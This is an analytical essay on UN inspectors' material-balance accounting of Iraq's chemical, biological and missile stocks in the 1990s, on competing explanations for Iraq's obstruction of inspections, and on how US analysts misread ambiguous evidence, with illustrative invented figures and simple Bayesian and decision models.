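UNSCOM tried to get round these problems by comparing everything Iraq had acquired with everything it could trace. It called this comparison, the material balance, the cornerstone of its verification work in the January 1999 report, which the Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors, Türk and van Walsum (1999), circulated with their *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*. The quantity left unexplained at the end is the residual:

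**Residual = acquired − used − destroyed under supervision − claimed destruction confirmed by remains or records − still held**

"Still held" means stock that inspectors have seen, so the residual would include hidden weapons along with anything the state had lost, counted twice or destroyed without leaving evidence.

Every term is an estimate, and the errors build up even though the formula subtracts. Suppose that the figure for munitions acquired is wrong by *a* and the figure for munitions used is wrong by *b*. The difference between them is then wrong by *a* − *b*, and the square of that error is *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*. If the two errors are independent and neither leans consistently up or down, the product *ab* is positive about as often as it is negative, and it averages out to zero. The typical squared error is then just the sum of the two squares. The same reasoning extends to any number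 of terms:

**Error of the residual = √(sum of the squared errors of the terms)**

An invented example shows how large this error can become. The "±" figures are standard deviations. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the true number lies within one standard deviation of the estimate about two thirds of the time and within two standard deviations about 95% of the time.

| Term (invented figures) | Munitions | Error |
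|---|---|---|
| Made | 100,000 | ±2,000 |
| Fired in war | 60,000 | ±5,000 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 28,000 | None |
| Secret destruction confirmed from remains | 8,000 | ±1,000 |
| Found in stock | 0 | None |
| **Residual** | **4,000** | **about ±5,500** |

The residual is 100,000 − 60,000 − 28,000 − 8,000 = 4,000 munitions. Its standard deviation is the square root of 2,000² + 5,000² + 1,000², or about 5,500, so a range of two standard deviations runs from about −7,000 to 15,000. Because the number of hidden munitions cannot be negative, the figures are consistent with anything from none to about 15,000.

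Even a perfect count of the excavated remains would reduce the error only from about 5,500 to 5,400, because most of it comes from the wartime figure. Halving the error in that figure would reduce the total error to about 3,400. The best way to reduce the uncertainty would therefore be to find old firing records, which may not exist.

Secrecy explains only part of the problem in this example. Suppose that the state had really destroyed 12,000 munitions itself, and that inspectors could confirm only 8,000 of them. If inspectors had watched all 12,000 being destroyed, the residual would have been zero. But the wartime records would have been no more accurate, so the residual's error would still have been about 5,400, and more than 10,000 munitions could still have been hidden.

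All of this assumes honest mistakes. If a state overstates the number of shells it fired by 6,000, it lowers the residual by 6,000, and the formula for random errors does not account for this. Even honest errors may not be independent if the same office compiled all the figures. If the three errors in the example all shifted the residual in the same direction, they would total 8,000.

### Iraq's figures balanced on paper

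In June 1996 Iraq gave UNSCOM a new declaration of its chemical programme. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997) sets out the balance for chemical munitions that UNSCOM drew from it:

| Iraq's declared figures, 1981–1990 stock | Munitions |
|---|---|
| Acquired, as empty casings | 247,263 |
| Filled and consumed, 1981–1988 | 101,080 |
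| Destroyed secretly by Iraq | 29,172 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM supervision | 38,537 |
| Discarded, or destroyed by bombing in 1991 | 78,264 |
| Difference | 210 |

The difference is less than a tenth of one percent of the total. UNSCOM described it as a margin of error, but it measures only how closely Iraq's own numbers agreed. A government hiding shells could make its numbers agree just as closely by declaring that it had bought fewer or fired more.

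UNSCOM could check little of the table. It had verified the munitions destroyed under its supervision, but it had no confirmation from suppliers for about 107,500 of the empty casings, and Iraq had provided no documents for the 101,080 munitions it said it had consumed by 1988.

In July 1998 an inspector at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical munitions used during the war with Iran. Its figures implied that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not give it back. The discrepancy was nearly thirty times the difference in Iraq's balance, and UNSCOM judged that it invalidated the starting point for its count of what remained in 1991. Iraq might have overstated how many bombs it had filled, or the air force might have kept poor records, so the discrepancy did not prove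 that 6,000 bombs were still hidden.

UNSCOM could not verify Iraq's account of the 1980s, so it did most of its detailed counting from the 127,941 munitions Iraq declared it had in January 1991. In Türk and van Walsum's copy of the report, UNSCOM warns that this kind of accounting depends on Iraq's totals, which UNSCOM had not always been able to confirm.

| What Iraq said had happened | Declared | Accepted by UNSCOM | Main items left open |
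|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions survived the 1991 war | 56,281 | Nearly all | Counting differences of several hundred |
| Bombing destroyed them | 41,998 | About 34,000 | About 2,000 empty; 550 filled with mustard |
| Iraq destroyed them secretly | 29,662 | About 13,660 | About 15,900 empty; about 100 filled with biological agent |

UNSCOM's rounded figures for the bombed munitions do not add up to the declared total. UNSCOM said it had high confidence in its count of what Iraq had physically presented, less in the figures for wartime losses, and the least in those for the secret destruction.

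### What UNSCOM's residuals measured

The Iraq Inquiry lists the main chemical quantities UNSCOM left unresolved as about 16,000 unfilled munitions, 550 munitions filled with mustard, and about 4,000 tons of key precursors, the ingredients for chemical agents. Each figure measured something different, though together they can be mistaken for an inventory of missing weapons.

Nearly all of the 16,000 were items that Iraq said it had melted: 15,000 empty rockets, 600 empty bombs of one type and about 300 of another. For the rockets and the 600 bombs, Iraq showed inspectors ingots. Inspectors could not tell from an ingot what had been melted to make it, so UNSCOM did not accept the ingots as adequate proof. The figure measured how much Iraq had melted without witnesses and was not evidence that the rockets still existed. Empty rockets were also harmless without agent to fill them, although a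 government with a secret supply of agent would have needed something to put it in.

The 550 mustard shells were more worrying, because mustard agent can last. Iraq first declared that the 1991 war had destroyed them, and later that it had lost them shortly after the war. It also argued that their contents would have decayed long ago. But in 1997 and 1998 inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells at an old storage site, and tests showed that the agent was still 94% to 97% pure. If the missing shells existed, Iraq could probably still have used them.

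Even so, the 550 shells were only about 4% of the mustard shells Iraq declared for January 1991, and an innocent explanation had some support. According to GulfLINK's *Update on Potential Mustard Agent Release at Ukhaydir Ammunition Storage Depot* (1997), a US government paper, inspectors found three mustard shells in April 1991 near a bunker bombed during the war, so an air raid could evidently leave shells lying about. The find could not explain where several hundred others had gone, and it also showed that shells might survive the bombing.

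UNSCOM treated a smaller shortfall in the same type of shell differently. Iraq had declared that 13,000 mustard shells survived the war, but inspectors counted 12,792, or 208 fewer. UNSCOM attributed such differences to the difficulty of counting large piles of weapons, which seems reasonable because its inspectors had seen the piles. Nobody had seen the 550 shells, so UNSCOM could not explain their absence as a counting error.

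The 4,000 tons is the easiest of the three figures to misread as an estimate of what Iraq still had. Iraq had declared that it made or bought more than 20,000 tons of precursor chemicals, and in 1997 UNSCOM could not verify about 4,000 tons of that total because it lacked information from the suppliers. Iraq might have turned those chemicals into agent and used them in the 1980s. The doubt still mattered, since UNSCOM said it could not rule out that Iraq had made several hundred more tons of agent than it admitted.

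A similar number in the 1999 annex could be confusing. Iraq declared that 3,915 tons of key precursors remained in January 1991. UNSCOM accounted for 2,850 tons of this. Iraq listed another 823 tons as war losses, and UNSCOM found evidence that bombing had destroyed them but could not measure the amount. UNSCOM partly accounted for the other 242 tons, which Iraq said it had destroyed secretly.

The real gap in the precursors was in how much was left over. Calculations based on what Iraq had obtained and used suggested 5,650 tons, which was 1,735 more than Iraq declared. The largest shortfall was in phosphorus trichloride, with a calculated leftover of 2,422 tons, of which inspectors destroyed only 650. Iraq blamed incomplete records, spills and leaks. That could have been an excuse, but the errors ran in both directions. Inspectors destroyed 576 tons of phosphorus oxychloride, 99 more than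 the calculated leftover of 477. Hiding stock could not have produced that surplus, so at least some of the underlying figures must have been wrong.

UNSCOM did not attempt a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of it. Some of Iraq's growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, could not be traced, and this missing medium could have produced more than three times the anthrax that Iraq had declared. Treating that estimate as an actual stock would mean assuming that Iraq used the medium, that the fermentation worked well, and that the anthrax survived.

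### What inspectors could still recover

Inspectors were able to check some of Iraq's secret destruction years later. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 85 of the 819 long-range missiles it had imported. Inspectors dug up the wreckage in 1996 and 1997, and laboratories identified engine remains from 83 of them. Numbered engine parts had survived the explosions, and the foreign supplier had given UNSCOM the serial numbers, so UNSCOM could compare the fragments with a list that did not come from Iraq. In November 1997 its members said they were satisfied that they had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819.

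Even this success had limits. UNSCOM relied on Iraqi documents to account for the 516 missiles that Iraq said it had used up during the war with Iran, and independent sources only partly supported those documents. It also found no remains of seven Iraqi-made missiles that Iraq claimed to have destroyed, and it had no inventory for more than 500 tons of missile fuel.

The remains of the special warheads showed roughly how many Iraq had destroyed, but cast doubt on what had been in them and when Iraq got rid of them. Inspectors recovered the remains of between 43 and 45 of the 45 warheads that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. Laboratories then found breakdown products of the nerve agent VX on some fragments, although Iraq denied ever having filled warheads with it. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed 15 biological warheads all at once, but physical evidence indicated that it had not. UNSCOM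 reasoned that if Iraq had kept some of them for longer, it might also have kept missiles to carry them.

Digging was least useful where Iraq had moved or melted the remains. Iraq said it had blown up and buried nine truckloads of missile-engine parts at Al Alam, near Tikrit. When inspectors excavated the site in September 1997, everything they found fitted into one 12-ton vehicle, and they could account for only 10% to 15% of the major engine components. Iraq then said it had secretly dug up the site in 1992 and melted most of the parts. UNSCOM looked for the metal from this and other melting, but could verify only 50 of an estimated 200 tons. Iraq next said it had thrown some of the material into rivers and canals.

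Iraq's later accounts could have been true, although it had certainly lied about the site before and this sequence looks like more lying. Each time UNSCOM disproved one version, Iraq replaced it with one that was harder to test, and inspectors had no good way to tell whether Iraq was finally admitting the truth or lying again.

Chemical traces had a similar weakness. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) describes how Iraq admitted only laboratory research on VX in 1991, then declared in 1996 that it had produced 3.9 tons. Iraq said it had poured the last 1.5 tons onto the ground. Samples from the dump sites contained a VX breakdown product and a stabilising chemical, which supported Iraq's claim to have dumped VX there, but UNSCOM could not work out the amount from the samples.

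Documents could provide some of the evidence that soil and scrap could not. The files that UNSCOM obtained from a chicken farm in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel's defection, supported many of Iraq's statements about its chemical research and showed that others were false. UNSCOM remained convinced that Iraq was withholding more files. Iraq repeatedly said that documents no longer existed, but then inspectors found them or Iraq produced them. Iraq once said that an official had recently destroyed an important document while cleaning his house.

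Even a completely honest Iraq could not have supplied all the missing information by itself, because some of it had to come from the foreign companies that had sold Iraq munitions and chemicals, and from their governments. These companies and governments had failed to answer many of UNSCOM's requests about the sales. UNSCOM wrote in its annex that it could make further progress on these purchases only with the suppliers' full cooperation.

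The Project on Defense Alternatives, a US research group, argued that more than 2,000 inspections that found no hidden weapons stores should have raised confidence. That is fair for a large stockpile, which needs buildings, guards and transport, but less persuasive for a few hundred shells in a country as large as Iraq.

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still held banned items or declare that it had met its obligations. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled access to the most basic information and a government that hid its weapons well would pass such a test. This was a good reason to keep the burden of proof on Iraq, but Iraq could no longer fully meet it, partly through its own fault. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* later acknowledged that proving a negative is "in many cases" impossible for a country under inspection, and that Iraq's secret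 destruction of its weapons had made full verification impossible.

In March 2003, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, was still telling the Security Council that Iraq needed to provide either credible accounts of the missing items or "the proscribed items, if they exist". Iraq had few such accounts to give, and the ISG later found that it had hardly any of the items.

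## Why Iraq behaved like a state with something to hide

Iraq had almost no banned weapons after 1991 and badly wanted sanctions to end, so it had reason to welcome inspectors who could confirm that the weapons were gone. Yet its officials blocked gates and hid papers, and in 1998 it stopped cooperating altogether. Until 1995 Iraq did have something to hide, because it was expanding Al Hakam under civilian cover and keeping weapons documents in safe houses. Its continued obstruction after it gave up the biological programme is harder to explain.

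Scholars and former officials have offered four main explanations for Iraq's behavior. Iraq's leaders may have feared that admitting old lies would bring more punishment, or that inspections would expose Saddam Hussein to assassination and bombing. They may have wanted Iran to think that Iraq still had banned weapons. Or they may have decided that sanctions would continue whatever they did.

Two sets of records help in choosing between these explanations. Saddam habitually recorded meetings with his advisers, and coalition forces captured many of the recordings in 2003. The National Security Archive has published the FBI's accounts of 20 interviews and five conversations with him in 2004. The recordings are probably the better guide, because in them Saddam was discussing decisions he still had to make, whereas in 2004 he was a prisoner with a reputation to defend. Even so, his advisers had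 good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear.

### The cost of admitting old lies

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders hurt their chances of sanctions relief whether they denied their past programmes or admitted them. The Security Council would not lift sanctions while Iraq denied the programmes, but each time Iraq admitted a lie, the Council had a new reason to doubt everything else Iraq had declared.

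Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, worked from captured records and the private archives of Iraqi scientists and officials. In a later seminar at Oxford, *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), she traced the problem to the spring of 1991. Iraq's weapons scientists advised Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the programmes, to declare everything, because they did not believe they could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Kamel decided to declare only what he thought outsiders already knew.

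The secret destruction that summer made this harder to undo, since Iraq could not report destroying a weapon without admitting it had owned one. Several officials later said independently that they had feared an attack if they revealed weapons nobody had known about.

By early 1995 UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme, and Iraq's leaders argued over what to do. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) quotes a recording of a meeting that May. Tariq Aziz wanted to admit to the programme, and told Saddam that France and Russia, which favoured easing sanctions, could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Kamel opposed admitting that Iraq had made biological weapons. According to Braut-Hegghammer, he argued that Iraq had written its other declarations to conceal them, so one admission would reopen every file.

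That July, Iraq compromised between these positions with a declaration that admitted to biological agents but not to weapons. The declaration was hard to believe because a state has little use for large quantities of agent that it cannot deliver.

Iraqi officials also had crimes to conceal. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials talked about the Nuremberg trials. Fear of being held to account may also explain why Iraqis snatched the air force document from UNSCOM's chief inspector in July 1998. Husam Amin, who ran the Iraqi directorate that dealt with inspectors, told the Iraq Survey Group that the leadership feared Iran would use evidence of chemical attacks to seek reparations. Aziz said instead that the document revealed sensitive details of how Iraq had delivered the weapons. Either way, Iraq was protecting secrets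 from the 1980s, but to UNSCOM it seemed to be hiding bombs.

Even when Saddam wanted to cooperate, his subordinates did not always obey. Braut-Hegghammer found that senior officials spent hours assuring their staff that an order to cooperate was genuine. Some scientists hid documents and centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. In the late 1990s the Military Industrial Commission hid some of its purchases from Amin's directorate, which was supposed to enforce the UN's rules inside Iraq.

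Saddam may not have been sure what his scientists were doing. In 2001 he asked Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry, whether he was running any programmes that Saddam did not know about. Huwaysh said no, and assumed that Saddam was testing him. Braut-Hegghammer reads such questions as a sign that the leadership could not oversee its own scientists. However, Kamel and Saddam's son Qusay had organised the concealment before 1995, so disobedience explains little of it.

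### Hussein Kamel's defection

In early August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, who were Saddam's daughters. He probably left mainly because of a feud with Saddam's son Uday. Support for sanctions was weakening at the time, and Iraq had been threatening to stop cooperating unless the Council lifted them. His defection forced Iraq to withdraw the threat and work out what he might reveal.

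One obvious danger was the archive of technical documents from all the weapons programmes, which Saddam's security forces had kept hidden since 1991, most recently in a house near the presidential palace. Qusay questioned the colonel in charge of the documents, who soon received an order to move them out of the city. The colonel's men took them to a farm west of Baghdad and, on further orders, began to burn them. After nearly two days the men had destroyed about a quarter of the documents.

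Then someone had the idea of blaming Kamel. The colonel's trucks carried the remaining boxes by night to Kamel's chicken farm. Rolf Ekéus, then UNSCOM's chairman, was in Baghdad and about to leave for Jordan to interview Kamel. About an hour before he left, an Iraqi official told him he should look at some documents found on Kamel's farm. The inspectors who examined the boxes noticed pebbles in the dust on top, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look long undisturbed. Iraq's stories about how the documents were found quickly lost credibility.

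Kamel met Ekéus and other inspectors in Amman on 22 August. He told them he had ordered Iraq's chemical weapons destroyed, and that none of its biological or chemical weapons or banned missiles remained, although Iraq had kept missile blueprints and moulds. In his interviews with the UN and US intelligence, he also described Iraq's biological warheads, its crash effort to build a nuclear bomb in 1990 and its secret buying network in Europe. The news that Iraq had hidden so much spread quickly, but his statement that the weapons were gone stayed confidential until the record of the interview leaked shortly before the 2003 war.

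The ISG later found that Kamel had been largely right about the weapons. He had overseen both the programmes and the destruction, so he was well placed to know. But he had also directed years of deception, so inspectors could not have ended their investigation on his word alone. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, supposedly after being promised a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

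Iraq's leaders hoped that the documents would earn them some goodwill. According to the ISG, about 500 nuclear scientists and officials signed statements promising to hide nothing more. UNSCOM instead concluded that Iraq had deceived it for years, on orders from the top, and began searching for documents and the people who had hidden them. U.S. Vice President Dick Cheney later cited the defection as evidence that "we often learn more as a result of defections" than from inspections.

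Iraq disclosed far more after August 1995 than it had before, but the outside world trusted it less, and Iraq in turn learned to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny and longer sanctions. The CIA's later review of its own errors called the handover a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. That seems too generous, since Iraq had burned part of the archive, lied about where the rest came from, and kept giving false accounts of its bulk biological agent until 2003.

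### Inspections and Saddam's safety

The Special Security Organisation (SSO), which guarded Saddam and his palaces, also helped coordinate the concealment of Iraq's weapons in the early 1990s. When UNSCOM set out to uncover the concealment system after Kamel's defection, its inspectors therefore asked to enter Saddam's residences and question his guards.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this made a workable agreement impossible. In their model, an agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating quickly, since otherwise the inspected state would be tempted to arm in secret. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where the leader sleeps and how well his guards are armed. Beyond some point, the inspecting state would gain more by using this information in an attack than by keeping the agreement. If τ is the chance that inspectors detect cheating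 in a given period, an agreement is possible only when

**lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that the inspected state can safely allow**

According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had hidden so much before that other states demanded inspections more intrusive than the regime could safely accept. In the 1990s the United States was secretly helping Saddam's domestic opponents to overthrow him. The CIA placed people on inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

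Saddam believed that inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers. A former official told the ISG that this was why he refused them access to a Ba'ath party headquarters in late 1998. The SSO also told its staff to hide papers about Saddam's family, prisoners and human rights abuses before inspectors arrived. An inspector who saw men carrying boxes of these papers out of the back of a building could not know what was in them.

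Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. Their explanation fits the late 1990s better than 1991, when the guards who fired warning shots were protecting nuclear equipment. They overstate their case when they claim that there would have been no war without this conflict between inspection and security. They point to the ISG as proof that sufficiently intrusive searches could have satisfied Washington, but even the ISG could not account for every biological bomb, and Iraq would still have been afraid to admit its old lies.

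### Ambiguity as a deterrent

Duelfer suggested a different motive in The Foreign Service Journal (2010). He wrote that Saddam had deliberately left it unclear whether he had weapons, in order to keep Iran off balance. According to Braut-Hegghammer, UN inspectors had raised a similar motive with Washington and London as early as 1992, saying that Iraq might fear looking disarmed and weak to its neighbours.

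The best evidence that Iraq was bluffing comes from Saddam himself. On 11 June 2004, he told his FBI interrogator that the threat from Iran was the main reason he had not let inspectors return. He said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react, and he thought the inspectors would have shown Iran where to strike. That is not the same as saying he pretended to have hidden weapons, because a leader can want to conceal weaknesses without bluffing. His fear that inspections would reveal targets is close to the security concern that Coe and Vaynman describe.

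The captured recordings offer less support for deterrence as a motive. Pauly found no new evidence in them that Iraq had been trying to deter Iran or its own people. In the meetings he quotes, Saddam and his advisers discuss how much to admit and how to get sanctions lifted. Iraq also told the world for years that it had no banned weapons, which would have made it harder to frighten Iran. Obstructing inspectors could still have left some doubt about whether the denials were true.

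Saddam left his own generals in doubt about whether Iraq had hidden weapons, though he had told senior colleagues at a meeting in 1998, "We have nothing; not even one screw." The ISG heard that he had told the generals to do their jobs and leave the rest to him, because he had "something in his hand". Many took this to mean a secret weapon. In December 2002 he surprised them by saying that Iraq had no such weapons, and morale fell sharply. The following March he told his ministers to resist for a week, after which he would take over, and some again thought he meant a secret weapon. The ISG thought he may have meant an insurgency.

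American certainty added to the confusion in Baghdad. Huwaysh knew of no weapons, but he began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden some when President George W. Bush spoke so firmly about them in September 2002.

### Whether sanctions would ever end

Pauly's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, places more of the responsibility on the United States. He argues that a threat changes a government's behaviour only if the government believes complying will stop the punishment. He calls the difficulty of convincing it the "assurance dilemma". Iraq's leaders took American threats seriously but increasingly doubted that compliance would bring relief.

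They had some grounds for this, since the United States could veto any Council decision that Iraq had finished disarming. In November 1993, after two years of resistance, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in the hope that the Council would lift sanctions at once, but the sanctions stayed in place. Ekéus later said that his strategy depended on a credible promise of relief, which American leaders could not give because lifting sanctions was "politically untenable" for them.

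In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said explicitly that the United States did not agree with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official US policy. Saddam repeatedly told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq had stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998, although it also had other grievances, including laboratory findings of VX that it believed were false.

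In a recording from August 1991, Saddam was already complaining that he had given up all his missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had not received "even a piece of bread" in return. But Iraq was still hiding most of what it had destroyed, so the United States did not know about the concession and could not reward it.

Iraq also turned down some relief. In April 1995 the Council agreed to let it sell oil to buy food and medicine, but Iraq did not accept until May 1996 because Saddam feared that the programme would reduce the pressure on the Council to lift sanctions completely. Pauly's argument is therefore strongest for the later 1990s, when Iraq had disclosed much more and Washington had openly linked sanctions to Saddam's removal.

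Saddam may also have thought that Washington already knew he had no weapons. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, he believed that the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he assumed that the Americans knew, their demands for proof would have looked to him like a pretext.

### When disclosure stops paying

The recordings most strongly support two of these explanations: Iraq's leaders feared the consequences of admitting old lies, and they doubted that sanctions would ever end. Concern for Saddam's safety best explains the disputes over access in the late 1990s. The evidence that Iraq was trying to deter Iran is weaker, because it comes mainly from what Saddam and his officials said after the war.

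The explanations can all be true at once. A simple comparison shows how they combine for a state that has already disarmed but has not fully admitted its past. Let *R* be the value of relief from sanctions. The state expects relief with probability *p* if it discloses everything and *q* if it keeps denying. Disclosure has a cost *D*, such as exposing the leader's security or past crimes. Denial has a cost *X*, which is the extra punishment the state expects for denying. Then

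**Value of disclosure = *pR* − *D***

**Value of denial = *qR* − *X***

Disclosure is the better choice when *p* is greater than *q* + (*D* − *X*)/*R*. In the invented example below, *R* is 100, *D* is 30, *X* is 10 and *q* is 10%.

| | Relief is credible (*p* = 80%) | Relief is not credible (*p* = 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 80 − 30 = **50** | 15 − 30 = **−15** |
| Deny | 10 − 10 = **0** | 10 − 10 = **0** |

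With these figures, disclosure is no longer worthwhile when the chance of relief falls below 30%. In the right-hand column, the state behaves as if it were guilty even though it has no weapons.

American hostility to Saddam and the cheater's dilemma both lowered *p*, the latter because each admission made Iraq's next declaration less believable. Fear for Saddam's safety raised *D*. If opening a palace could get the leader killed, *D* might be 85, and the state would refuse even with an 80% chance of relief. Any wish to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq had weapons would also raise *D*, since full disclosure would end that uncertainty.

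After Kamel defected, his revelations meant that Iraq lost less by admitting the same facts and was more likely to be caught if it denied them. If *D* falls to 10 and *X* rises to 30, disclosure is worth 5 and denial −20, even when relief remains unlikely. This fits Pauly's observation that Iraq usually admitted what it thought the other side already knew.

According to one of his advisers, Saddam believed by mid-to-late 2002 that support for sanctions had eroded so much that they would inevitably end. That belief would raise *q*. With the original costs and a *q* of 50%, disclosure would be worthwhile only if it offered more than a 70% chance of relief.

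Similarly, *X* includes a threatened punishment only if the state could avoid it by disclosing. An invasion that would happen anyway gives the state no reason to disclose. The comparison also assumes that a leader who chooses disclosure can carry it out. If his subordinates hide papers, he may suffer the consequences of admitting old lies and gain little of the trust he hoped for.

The comparison describes Iraq only from about 1996, because before then the regime was still protecting a biological programme.

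### The order to cooperate in 2002

In early 2002, as American accusations grew, Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers. According to internal correspondence that Braut-Hegghammer examined, they worried that this would expose former suppliers, reveal details of their missiles and break international rules against spreading weapons knowledge, but nobody objected that it would expose an active programme.

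In November the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which demanded a new declaration and immediate access to every site. Saddam then changed course, and in December he ordered senior officials to "cooperate completely" with the inspectors. The Republican Guard, his elite force, was to keep "open house" day and night and show the inspectors even its battle plans if they asked. Commanders searched their own units for remnants of old weapons. The government later dropped its opposition to U-2 flights and to private interviews with scientists. By the time the inspectors left in March, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the ISG.

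The promise of relief was no more credible than before, so Pauly's theory would not predict this change, as he acknowledges. The most likely reason for the change is that Saddam feared an invasion and thought cooperation might still prevent it. Saddam also hoped that inspections that found nothing would finally end sanctions.

But outsiders had seen Iraq give way under threat many times and then turn out to be hiding something else. Iraq submitted its new declaration on 7 December. Braut-Hegghammer found that officials had removed some historical details Iraq had declared before, because they feared that anything ambiguous would count as a violation. Other states then accused Iraq of holding information back. To avoid trouble, officials also told their staff not to use the words "nerve gas" in any communication, but an outsider who learned of the order could easily take it for a cover-up.

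Some subordinates still refused to cooperate, and the leadership made concessions one at a time, which made the concessions look reluctant. In early 2003 Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, proposed ways to settle the remaining questions about the 1991 destruction. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Blix thought the proposals could have worked within months, or perhaps weeks. Even then, the inspectors could not have accounted for every item. By January, Saddam had decided that war was inevitable.

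He may have been right. Pauly cites several signs that Bush had made up his mind during 2002 and concludes that Saddam could have done nothing to prevent an invasion. In February 2003, Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, urged Iraqi officials over dinner in Baghdad to be more forthcoming. Amin answered that the war would come whatever either side did.

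## How analysts took ambiguous signs for hidden weapons

In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it probably had a chemical stockpile of up to 500 metric tons. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, almost the only thing they got right was that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit. President Bush had appointed the commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out how the agencies had gone so wrong.

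Some of the analysts' information was false because a source had made it up. But many of the signs they relied on were real, and they drew the wrong conclusions from them. Iraqi guards did block inspectors, trucks did move ammunition between depots, and Iraq did buy high-strength aluminium tubes.

### How much obstruction could prove

Obstruction is evidence of hidden weapons only so far as a state with weapons is likelier to obstruct than a state without them. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

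**New odds = old odds × (probability of the sign if Iraq has stocks ÷ probability of the sign if it has none)**

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the sign should not change anyone's mind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts with odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that Iraq has hidden stocks. She thinks Iraq would obstruct inspectors with a probability of 0.9 if it had stocks and 0.3 if it had none. Obstruction is then 3 times as likely if Iraq has stocks, so seeing it raises her odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. A second analyst agrees with her except that he thinks even a disarmed Iraq would obstruct with a probability of 0.8. His ratio is 1.125, so the same obstruction raises his odds only to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

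Both analysts judge equally well how Iraq would behave if it were hiding weapons. They disagree only about how it would behave if it had none, which is harder to imagine and easier to forget. Iraq's leaders had several reasons to obstruct inspectors even if they had no weapons, including fear for Saddam's safety, so the second analyst's figure was probably closer to the truth for the late 1990s.

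Analysts can also err by reusing evidence that already went into their starting odds. According to the WMD Commission, analysts began from Iraq's history: its past use of chemical weapons, its successful concealment and its failure to account for old stockpiles. If the 80% already reflects a decade of obstruction, an analyst cannot count that obstruction again to reach 92%.

### Searches that found nothing

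Inspectors also searched many places without finding stocks. Suppose they had a 50% chance of finding nothing if Iraq had stocks, and were certain to find nothing if it had none. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, which cuts the second analyst's odds from 4.5:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of about 69%.

| Belief that Iraq has stocks | Disarmed Iraq would seldom obstruct (0.3) | Disarmed Iraq would usually obstruct (0.8) |
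|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% |
| After obstruction | 92% | 82% |
| After fruitless searches | 86% | 69% |
| After the same searches, if the analyst credits every empty site to concealment | 92% | 82% |

The last row describes an analyst who explains every empty site by saying that Iraq hides things well. He assumes that inspectors would have found nothing even if the stocks existed, which makes the ratio 1, so his estimate would stay at 82% even after reports of a thousand empty sites.

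His assumption might be sound for a few crates buried in the desert, but it is much less plausible for hundreds of tons of weapons that an army is getting ready to use. The people who searched in 2003 did not really believe it. David Kay, the ISG's first special adviser, admitted that they had "expected the job of actually discovering deployed weapons to be easier" (quoted in Brookings 2016). If they expected an easy search, its failure should have been strong evidence against the theory.

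An analyst who doesn't lower his estimate when sites turn up empty is also inconsistent. If he puts the chance that stocks exist at 82%, and a search has a 50% chance of finding any that do, he should expect it to succeed about 41% of the time. A find would raise his estimate to 100%. If an empty result leaves it at 82%, his average estimate after the search will be about 89%. His estimate before the search should equal that average, so he has to drop to 69% when the search fails.

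An empty site can never be evidence of hidden stocks. If Iraq has no stocks, the probability that a site is empty is already 1, and hidden stocks cannot raise it. Something else at the site, such as freshly scraped soil, might be suspicious, but then the soil is the evidence, and the analyst has to ask how often soil is scraped for other reasons.

How much later searches should lower the odds that Iraq had hidden weapons depends on whether inspectors looked somewhere new. If a second and third search were each as good as the first and independent of it, each would halve the odds again, and the second analyst's estimate would fall to 53% and then 36%. But if inspectors missed the weapons the first time because they were looking in the wrong sort of place, they would probably miss them again if they searched there again.

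### The CIA's review of its own mistakes

The CIA examined its analysts' reasoning in a secret review, "Misreading Intentions", dated 5 January 2006. The National Security Archive (2012) requested the review after noticing a footnote in a Senate report. The CIA released it almost six years after the request, with much of the text blacked out.

Several of these appear in Time. On the secret destruction of 1991, the CIA wrote that Iraq's leaders "appear to have panicked" when inspections were more intrusive than they expected, which broadly matches the ISG's account. The CIA also judged that after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq decided it could no longer keep up large-scale deception under sanctions and moved towards disclosure.

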